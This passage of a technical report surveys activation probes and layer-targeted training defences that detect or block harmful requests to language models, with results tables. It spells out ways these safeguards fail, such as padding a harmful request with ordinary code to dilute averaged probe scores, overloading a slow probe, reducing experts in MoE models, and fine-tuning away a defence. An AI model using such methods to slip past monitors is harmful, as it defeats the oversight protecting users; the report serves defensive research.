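where w and b are learned. A prompt may have thousands of tokens, and the system needs one decision about it, so it has to combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them:

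f = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the system raises an alert when the average is above 0. A prompt with 200 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones averages (1,000 − 100) / 300 = 3, which triggers the alert. If the user pastes in enough ordinary code to bring the prompt to 10,000 tokens, the average drops to (1,000 − 9,800) / 10,000 = −0.88, and the same request does not trigger it.

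Attention pooling lets the probe give some tokens more weight than others. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, a small MLP first turns each hidden state xⱼ into a vector yⱼ. The probe then computes

f = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

where both sums run over all tokens. The learned vector v scores each token, and q decides how much the score counts. A probe can have several such heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their results.

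If q · y is 3 for the harmful tokens above and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one. The 10,000-token prompt now scores 0.74 and triggers the alert. But at a million tokens, close to Gemini's limit, the score is −0.98, so attention pooling still fails when the prompt is long enough.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, since the example scores 5 at any length. But every harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would have a 63% chance of triggering an alert.

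A compromise is to average over a short stretch of text and take the highest of these local averages. A moving average does much the same with less memory:

mⱼ = 0.5 × sⱼ + 0.5 × mⱼ₋₁

The scores here are probabilities. A single token with a score of 1 among zeros raises m only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. With a cut-off of 0.8, the system would flag the run of three but not the isolated token.

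The cut-off also has to reflect how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, the operator gets about 100 false alarms for every attack. False alarms need to be far rarer if an alert blocks the user than if it sends the conversation to a more careful classifier.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model, and the researchers did not test probes that read every layer. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts with whole code repositories added, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

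The main new probe designs replace the averaging step. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax, which it had not been given.

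The table compares these with older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier with a written prompt.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
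| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe caught most short attacks but almost none of the long ones. The attention probe did little better on long attacks, as the arithmetic above suggests. Kramár and colleagues say at one point that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts, but this one raised none. MultiMax did raise false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

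Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as many computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-window probe was nearly as accurate after training on short prompts alone, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further tests.

Kramár and colleagues combined each method's error rates into one overall error, giving a false alarm on an unrelated request 10 times the weight of a missed attack. Because of this weighting, the linear probe's overall error was only 6.2%, even though it missed nearly every long attack. The rolling-window probe's error was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%. They write that one variant of their probe outperformed every language model, but in their results table it ranks behind both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

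A probe is still better value, since it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The two can also be combined. The combined system uses the probe's classification when the score is below a low cut-off or above a high one, and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

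The remaining errors were mostly on inputs whose intent is harder to recognise. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. It also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer legitimate conversations about it. Every method, including the language models, missed a substantial share of requests that Gemini had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have made much progress against attackers who adapt to the defence.

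### Anthropic's probes and classifiers

Anthropic adopted probes to reduce the computation needed for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version of these classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests several lower-computation designs on the largest model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The designs were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. A probe on the average hidden state performed worse than the smallest separate classifier, which needed 0.6% of the main model's computation. The moving-average version of the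 same probe performed between separate classifiers that needed 2% and 9%.

Another probe did about as well. It read the activations at the last token of a prompt that ended with an added question, which asked whether the text contained harmful biological information. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant evidence at that position, but processing the extra text raises the overhead to roughly 3%.

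Researchers copied the model's last layer and retrained only the copy as a classifier, leaving the model that answers users unchanged. This classifier performed about as well as a separate one needing 25% of the main model's computation, but needed only about 4% in an illustrative estimate. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear further gain. Early experiments had shown that linear probes worked well up to the last layer, so a monitor on a running model doesn't have to read the middle layers.

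In the 2026 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues concatenate each token's activations from every layer and apply one linear probe to the result. Using fewer layers consistently made detection worse. This fits Jiao and Anderson's finding that, in shortened models, combining many layers works better than using the best single one. It also suggests that the Gemini probes might improve if they read more than one layer.

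The probe also follows the answer as the model writes it, which complicates training. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token before it knows how the exchange will end. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to call them harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens to get z, then weight the training error at each position t by

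exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

If an exchange has two positions, scored −2 and 3, their weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange low with almost no penalty. Training strongly discourages a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, because the false alarm gets nearly all the weight.

In use, the probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum:

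z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's. Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two separate classifiers because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computation, relative to the older system | Production traffic refused |
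|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

During a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to serve the model.

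Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. The improvement in the table is smaller, because their rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The two systems without a probe refused less than the final one. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The clear gain from adding the probe is that the system needs less compute.

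Red-teamers, who are paid to attack the system, spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on every test question. They found weaknesses less often than in the older system, but the counts are too small to rank the newer versions against each other.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out a risk of putting a probe first. If an attacker can get the probe to classify a harmful prompt as harmless with high confidence, the stronger classifier never receives the prompt.

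### Finding the harmful part of a long session

The Anthropic and Gemini probes were trained on labels for whole conversations or exchanges. But an agent may work for hours on ordinary tasks and do something harmful in one step, and an operator would like to know which one. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI built a probe to identify such steps, using the company's model Beam.

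A language model divided about 52,000 training conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The probe reads the input to block 26 of Beam (counting from zero), reduces its 5,120 numbers to 64, and passes those to a small recurrent network, which updates a summary of the conversation with every token. The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters.

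Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that were identical except that one had a label for each chunk of a conversation and the other had a single label for the whole conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes with chunk labels scored about 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, while those with whole-conversation labels scored about 0.64. The probes with whole-conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm at all (0.96 against 0.95).

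The probe's main cut-off was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. These figures overstate the probe's lead, because it also wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3, and had trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels. The two were nearly level on whole conversations, where the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%.

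Most of the false alarms on chunks came from conversations that contained harm elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues looked through the flagged chunks, many seemed harmful, so some of these false alarms are probably labeling errors.

The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, while Kimi K3 wrongly flagged 0.03%. The text classifiers also did better than the probe on isolated cybersecurity requests at low false-alarm rates. An operator who mainly receives single questions may therefore gain less from this probe than one who runs long agent sessions.

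### Running a probe inside a serving system

A probe needs little arithmetic, but connecting it to the software that serves a model can slow the model down. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam on four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users, holding back each token until its score had arrived. When the probe shared one of the GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but it also added 25% more hardware, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

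*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on deployed models and the ways these probes can go wrong. One difficulty is telling whose activations a probe is reading. Serving software processes tokens from many users in one large table to use the hardware efficiently, and the rows change at every step as requests arrive and finish. The library therefore has to match each row to a request and a token position at every step. A mismatch could stop one user's conversation because of what another user wrote.

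The software may also pass the probe the wrong values. In the notation of this report's first section, a probe on the residual stream takes hₖ as input. For Llama models, the serving program vLLM postpones the final addition in each layer and returns the MLP update mₖ separately from the rest of the sum. Code that takes only the first result therefore gets mₖ instead of hₖ, and the probe produces meaningless scores that look normal. Khatri checks for this by comparing the captured values with those from a simpler program that runs the same model.

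The operator also has to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. If it waits, the probe can stop an answer before the next token, but a slow probe delays the user. In vLLM, waiting can delay every user whose tokens are in the same batch. If the model doesn't wait, the probe may fall behind. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. The probe missed about half of the activations when the system could discard them, and the model's throughput roughly halved when it had to wait.

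If the probe exceeds its time limit, the system can either let the text through, which an attacker might exploit by overloading the system, or stop the answer, which interrupts harmless users whenever the probe breaks down. Even when an alert arrives in time, vLLM finishes its current step before stopping the request, so it usually produces at least one more token.

Khatri's own speed measurements used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor, and the probes' effect was too small to distinguish from normal variation. These measurements are weak evidence about large models on GPUs, where each step is much faster and a delay of the same length matters more.

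### Detecting harm after refusal has failed

Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the harm signal intact, as the role-play attack on Llama-3.1-8B did. A probe reads that signal directly, so its result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

The Beam study supports this. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on recorded conversations in which an automated attacker had got past Beam's own safeguards. The probe flagged the large majority, mostly before the answer began. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and some kinds of harmful request still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed.

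Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal can return in the answer, so a probe that reads the answer can detect harm it missed in the prompt. The probes for Claude and Beam can use this signal, whereas Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts.

An attack can also weaken the harm signal itself, and then the probe may fail together with the refusal. A separate classifier is less exposed to this because it has its own activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that a probe might hold up less well than a separate classifier when attackers target it directly, partly because the probe sits inside the attacked model.

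### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model at one layer, so the probe can fail after the model is fine-tuned. Suppose a probe with w = (1, 0) flags scores above 4, and harmful requests have the state (5, 0), which scores 5. Fine-tuning then moves their state to (3, 4). The signal is as strong as before, since the vector still has length 5, but the score drops to 3 and the probe misses the requests. A new probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) would score them 5 again.

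Retraining or deleting only layers above the layer a probe reads leaves its score for any given text exactly the same. Changes to lower layers, which ordinary fine-tuning includes, can shift the score. If a probe reads every layer, as Anthropic's does, a change to any layer can affect its score, and deleting one removes part of its input. Khatri warns that new model versions, prompt templates and subject areas can all make a probe less accurate.

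A probe can fail when the model runs to a different depth than it did when the probe was trained. If a token exits at layer 20, a probe at layer 26 gets no state for it. If the system copies the exit state to the skipped layers, as CALM does, the probe gets a state unlike those it was trained on. Looped models may have a similar problem. Ouro-1.4B's refusal direction changes considerably between the first loop and the last, so a probe fitted after the fourth loop might work poorly after the first. Azizi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each loop.

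Refitting a probe after a model update takes much less work than building the first one, because the labels on the training texts still apply. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on conversations that other models had written, which they ran through Beam to get its activations. An operator can likewise run the same labelled texts through the updated model, retrain the probe and choose a new cut-off. Conversations with the old model may not cover everything the new one does, so the operator would still need some fresh examples to test the probe.

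## Defences placed at chosen layers

A probe reads a model's hidden states without changing them. Other defences retrain the model so that harmful text produces different hidden states at layers the developers choose. A hidden state depends only on its own layer and the ones before it, so this choice also determines which deployments get the defence.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer retrains layers 10 to 20 of a 32-layer chat model and freezes the rest. Each of these eleven layers now adds one extra unit along the refusal direction when the request is harmful, and the model needs ten extra units to refuse. Four deployments read the same request at different depths:

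| Readout | Retrained layers included | Extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | None | 0 |
| Layer 16 | 10 to 16 | 7 |
| Layer 30 | 10 to 20 | 11 |
| Layer 32 (the end) | 10 to 20 | 11 |

For the same tokens, the state at layer 8 is identical to the undefended model's. The state at layer 16 includes part of the change, which isn't enough for a refusal in this example. The states at layer 30 and at the end of the model include all of it, provided the operator keeps the layers in between. If the operator prunes layers 12 to 19, only layers 10, 11 and 20 still contribute, and the total falls to three units.

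The effects of real layers don't add up this neatly. Layers 21 to 32 keep their old weights but receive new inputs, so they can amplify the change or cancel it. A late readout includes the whole defence, but the layers in between may have cancelled its effect. Zhong and Li suppressed most of Llama's refusals by adding a persona vector at layer 20, which shows how much refusal behaviour can be lost above a defence like this one.

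Papers also tend to report the layer where the training objective measures the hidden state, which may not be where the weights change. An objective at layer 20 can change any trainable weights in layers 1 to 20, but none above. The hidden state at layer 8 is certain to stay the same only if the developer froze layers 1 to 8.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Instead of teaching the model to refuse, their method disrupts the hidden states it needs to write a harmful answer. If h is the original model's state for a harmful text and h′ is the retrained model's, training minimises

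max(0, cos(h, h′))

If h is (5, 0), the loss is 0.6 when the new state is (3, 4) and 0 when it is (0, 5). Turning the state further does not lower the loss. A second term, ‖h − h′‖, penalizes changes to the states of ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the disruption term and ends with the two terms weighted equally.

Zou and colleagues applied the method at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over ten test settings, nine of them attacks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. For prefilling, an attack that starts the model's answer with harmful words, the share fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. General ability barely changed, but the refusal rate in a sample of real, mostly harmless conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

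They also gave the original and retrained models the same opening of a harmful answer and compared their states at each layer. The states differed sharply from layer 10 upwards but only slightly at layer 5. A deployment that reads layer 5 would therefore get almost none of the defence, although nobody seems to have measured how such a deployment would behave.

Products that read only the prompt may not benefit from this defence, whichever layer they use. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers without the user's requests, to get past Llama's existing refusals. They also added refusals to the text whose states should stay the same. The training therefore targets the answer, so an image generator that reads a harmful request might receive nearly the same states as before, even from layer 30.

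*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate for attacks that optimise the input vectors directly. Ordinary chat users can't do that, so the result mainly undermines the claim that the defence is robust against attackers who control the model's internals.

The layer numbers don't transfer reliably between models either. When Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers as a comparison for their own method, the average harm score over four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen2.5-7B. Longer training and a different pair of layers, 9 and 24, did not fix the weaker result in Qwen.

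### RMU unlearning

Circuit breakers grew out of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU aims to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks, so that the model cannot answer well even if it tries. For hazardous text, it minimises

‖h′ − c × u‖

where u is a fixed random direction and c is a large constant. If u is (0, 1) and c is 100, training pulls a state of (3, 4) towards (0, 100), which is unlike anything the later layers learned to process.

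*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as changing activations within a small window of MLP layers, and criticises it for disturbing them without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. Zou and colleagues found that c needs a lot of tuning, and a version of the RMU objective failed to converge when they tried it in place of their own. These results count against using RMU to stop jailbreaks, but they don't measure how well it removes knowledge.

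Readouts above the window, including those for search or image generation, should get the disturbed states, because the method doesn't depend on a written refusal. A readout below the window would still get whatever hazardous information the lower layers hold. No published study seems to have tested either case.

### Layer-specific editing

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted runs of consecutive layers until a model answered a harmful request. They chose to edit the layers that appeared most often in those runs, which in four models were mostly early layers.

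Next, they used the logit lens to find layers that favoured the harmful answer during a successful jailbreak. At each layer, they divided the lens's value for the harmful word the model actually wrote by its highest value for any word. For example, if the highest value is 0.6 for "Sorry", and the model wrote "Sure", which has 0.4, the ratio is 0.67. They targeted layers whose ratio averaged above 0.5.

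Training then makes a safe answer Y more likely at every target layer t, by minimising

−log P(Y | harmful request, hₜ)

In Mistral-7B, the target layers were 29, 30 and 31 (the last, counting from zero), while the edited weights were in layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15. This defence is unusual among those here because its objective is to produce safe words from more than one readout. It should also help when the model exits early at layer 29 or 30, but Zhao, Li and colleagues tested only the full model's answers.

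They compared different places to edit. The attack figures are averages over PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

| Edited layers in Mistral-7B | Average attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11% | 7.08 |
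| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Editing layer 26 achieved little, although it lies just below the layers where the model has to produce safe words. This fits the transplant experiments on Llama, in which late layers could produce a refusal once earlier layers supplied the right signal. But editing layer 4 alone worked slightly better than editing eight layers that included three late ones, so the effects don't add up layer by layer.

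Editing layers 2 to 9 gave the strongest protection but the worst conversational performance. Zhao, Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the weaker conversation to the model refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but they don't report how often it refused such requests.

### HARC

Many jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal, the harm signal or both. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues developed, tries to make the two signals appear together. Let p(harm) be the cosine between the state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and let p(refuse) be the cosine between the state at the template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

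max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(refuse))

If a role-play attack leaves p(harm) at 0.6 but pushes p(refuse) down to 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refuse)), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. A matching pair of losses applies to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

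The formula only adds two separate shortfalls and doesn't make either signal depend on the other, so any coupling has to come from training on both at once.

HARC also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalises changes in its word probabilities on harmless ones. It picks four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ most but each stays similar between prompt and answer. These were layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

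The harm score below is a judge's average rating of answers to four kinds of attack, rescaled so that 0 is safest and 1 is worst. Ability is the average score on five general tests. DPO is ordinary preference training, and RepBend is another method that changes hidden states.

| Model | Training | Harm score | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 |
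| | Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 |
| | DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 |
| | RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 |
| | HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| | HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| | Circuit breakers | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| | DPO | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| | RepBend | 0.019 | 100% | 0.462 |
| | HARC | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |
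| | HARC, then DPO | 0.260 | 5.7% | 0.711 |

HARC offers the best balance in both models. It is weak against CodeAttack, which hides the request in code. In Llama, HARC reduced the harm score for that attack only from 0.350 to 0.290, because the hidden request produces little of either signal for training to strengthen.

Chua and colleagues credit the low refusal rate to the narrowness of the intervention, but their ablation points mostly to the penalty on changed word probabilities. Llama trained on refusals alone refused 23.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding the penalty reduced this to 6.5%, and adding the losses on the two directions reduced it to 3.5%. Those losses did more for safety, roughly halving the harm score on three attacks from 0.233 to 0.120.

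The advantage was smaller in larger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the harm score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second benchmark, CoCoNot. In Llama-3.1-70B, these refusals rose from 4.8% to 6.5% on XSTest and from 2.0% to 7.4% on CoCoNot.

After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more alike in the four chosen layers and the layers above them, but their similarity changed little in the layers below. An early exit halfway through the model would therefore probably miss most of HARC's effect. Even FLUX.2 klein, which reads its Qwen encoder up to 75% of the way through, would stop about where HARC's chosen layers begin in Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody seems to have tested HARC in a shortened model or an image generator.

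A loss at layer 25 can change any trainable weights below it, because gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, generally flow back through the lower layers. Chua and colleagues attribute the small change in those layers to gradients not reaching them, but the 84 million trainable weights they report match the number in small matrices added to all 32 layers of Llama. The cosine between two directions can also stay the same while both directions move. HARC's states at layer 8 may therefore differ from the original model's, unlike those in the worked example.

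### SafeStart and models that use fewer experts

Some deployments save computation by making layers narrower and still run the full stack. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs called experts replace the single MLP in most or all layers. A router picks a few for each token and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ is an expert and wᵢ is its weight. Some models also have shared experts that process every token. An operator can use fewer experts to speed up the model, often by changing one line in the settings.

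In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to refusal. They kept about two-thirds of the usual experts and wrapped 472 harmful requests in a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The share of harmful answers rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 24.2% to 33.7% in OLMoE and from 43.6% to 50.2% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. General knowledge scores on MMLU fell by less than two points in these models, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Two of the seven models in the main test, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change in safety without the template.

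The difference between models depends partly on how they treat the weights of the remaining experts. Some models leave these weights unchanged. If four experts have weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.7, so the layer's experts contribute less to the residual stream. Other models rescale the remaining weights to keep the total constant. All five models that don't rescale gave more harmful answers at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that do, only Qwen3 gave more harmful answers, and only with so few experts that its accuracy collapsed.

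Most of the damage happens by the first token of the answer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at that token. To find the layers responsible, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had the reduced model choose the first token and the original model write the rest. They then reset the final prompt token's component along the refusal direction to its original value in different ranges of layers. The table shows the percentage-point rise in harmful answers over the original model.

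| Where they restored the refusal direction | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 15.5 | 5.1 |
| From halfway up to three-quarters | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| From three-quarters to near the top | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| At the halfway layer only | 12.9 | 1.7 |

Restoring random directions left the rise in harmful answers almost unchanged. The removed experts came from every layer, yet repairing one direction in a middle band undid nearly all the damage at the first token. As with the MLP repairs in Qwen3-8B, the lower band may do better partly because it comes first. The result didn't hold in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where the first token didn't cause the rise, so restoring the direction at that token couldn't explain or reverse the rise.

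SafeStart uses a simpler fix that doesn't require knowing which layers matter for safety. It runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. On 889 new requests, the rate of harmful answers was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points above the original model's, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 points without SafeStart. It kept at least 85% of the speed gain in small batches. Refusals of harmless prompts returned to about the original rate, which was already high for Qwen1.5-MoE, at 24%.

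Because SafeStart uses the full set of experts for the prompt, the prompt's states match the original model's at every layer. SafeStart would therefore not affect a system that reads only those states, but it would save that system no computation. SafeStart protects less when an answer turns harmful later. With a template that dictates the opening words, Ling-lite's rate of harmful answers was 12.5 points higher than the original model's under SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points higher when it used fewer experts throughout. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested only models that run all their layers.

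### Any-Depth Alignment

Any-Depth Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues, concerns depth in the response, but its two versions also depend on the model's layers, in different ways.

The first version needs no training. At regular intervals, the system copies the conversation so far, inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise it discards them and continues the original answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, and this check raised the figure to over 95%, even with 500-token openings.

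The second version applies a linear probe to the inserted tokens without generating any text. After a 500-token harmful opening, it stopped 99.7% to 100% of Gemma-2-9B's answers on four benchmarks, compared with 79% to 94% for the first version. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the first version flagged 6.2%.

The written check relies on the model's ability to refuse, so it would probably fail in a shortened model that has lost this ability. A comparison in full-depth models supports this. The written check did worse on less well-aligned models, such as a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, while the probe still caught nearly everything.

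Zhang and colleagues found that probes trained on the inserted tokens were more accurate than probes trained on the last generated token at every layer they tried. An operator could therefore probably fit the probe to a layer that a shortened model still runs. The evidence for this is only partial, because they took all their measurements in complete models.

After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-2-9B, the probe still caught over 99% of answers with 100-token harmful openings. This is better than one might expect from a probe fitted to the original model's hidden states, though the fine-tuning used a low learning rate and changed only small added matrices.

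### Which readouts each defence reaches

The table combines the published layer choices with the rule from the worked example. The coverage is inferred, except for the measurements in the last column.

| Defence | Where it acts | Readouts it should reach | Readouts it probably misses | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Objective at layers 10 and 20 of 32 | Layer 20 and above; partly layers 10 to 19 | Well below layer 10; prompt-only products | Little change in states at layer 5 |
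| RMU | A window of MLP layers | Above the window | Below the window | None found |
| Layer-specific editing, Mistral-7B | Weights in layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15; objective at 29 to 31 | The last three layers; partly from layer 2 up | Layers 0 and 1 | Full-depth answers only |
| HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | Objective at layers 25 to 28 | Layer 28 and above | Most readouts below layer 25 | Similarity of the two directions at each layer |
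| SafeStart | All layers, for the prompt and first eight answer tokens | Any layer's prompt states | Harm that starts later in the answer | Full-depth answers only |
| Any-Depth Alignment, written check | The full model, during the answer | Chat models that can still refuse | Shortened models that can't; products without a reply | Full-depth answers only |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | One layer, during the answer | Chat models that run at least to the probe's layer | Products without a reply | Probe accuracy at each layer |

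### One band of layers or many?

A defence in the early layers reaches the most readouts, because every later layer receives the changed state. Results from layer-specific editing suggest that early placement can also work well against attacks. The main drawback is that every ability built on those layers must also work from the changed state. Editing layers 2 to 9 reduced conversation quality twice as much as editing layer 4 alone, and more than three times as much as editing a mix of early and middle layers.

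A high, narrow defence like HARC changes ordinary behaviour less, but shallow readouts don't detect it and an attacker with access to the weights can remove it quickly. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC model to its original behaviour, while circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the hidden state each method changes. Freezing the layers that hold a defence might protect it from a customer's ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker can unfreeze them.

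RepBend, which acts on harmful text from layer 20 to the top, resisted the fine-tuning attack completely but refused 88% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Llama. In Qwen it refused all of them and followed almost no instructions, so the training in this comparison probably went wrong. These results therefore don't show that a defence spread over many layers has to refuse so many harmless prompts.

The better evidence comes from methods that train for several readouts. Random-depth training and SafeBridge made looped models safer when they stopped early, but those models still refused many harmless prompts at shallow depths. At a shallow readout, the model has had fewer layers to turn recognition of harm into selective refusal, so it may be easier to train it to refuse more often on all prompts. Layer-wise PPO avoided this over-refusal in a vision-language model, though each training run covered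 only one encoder layer.

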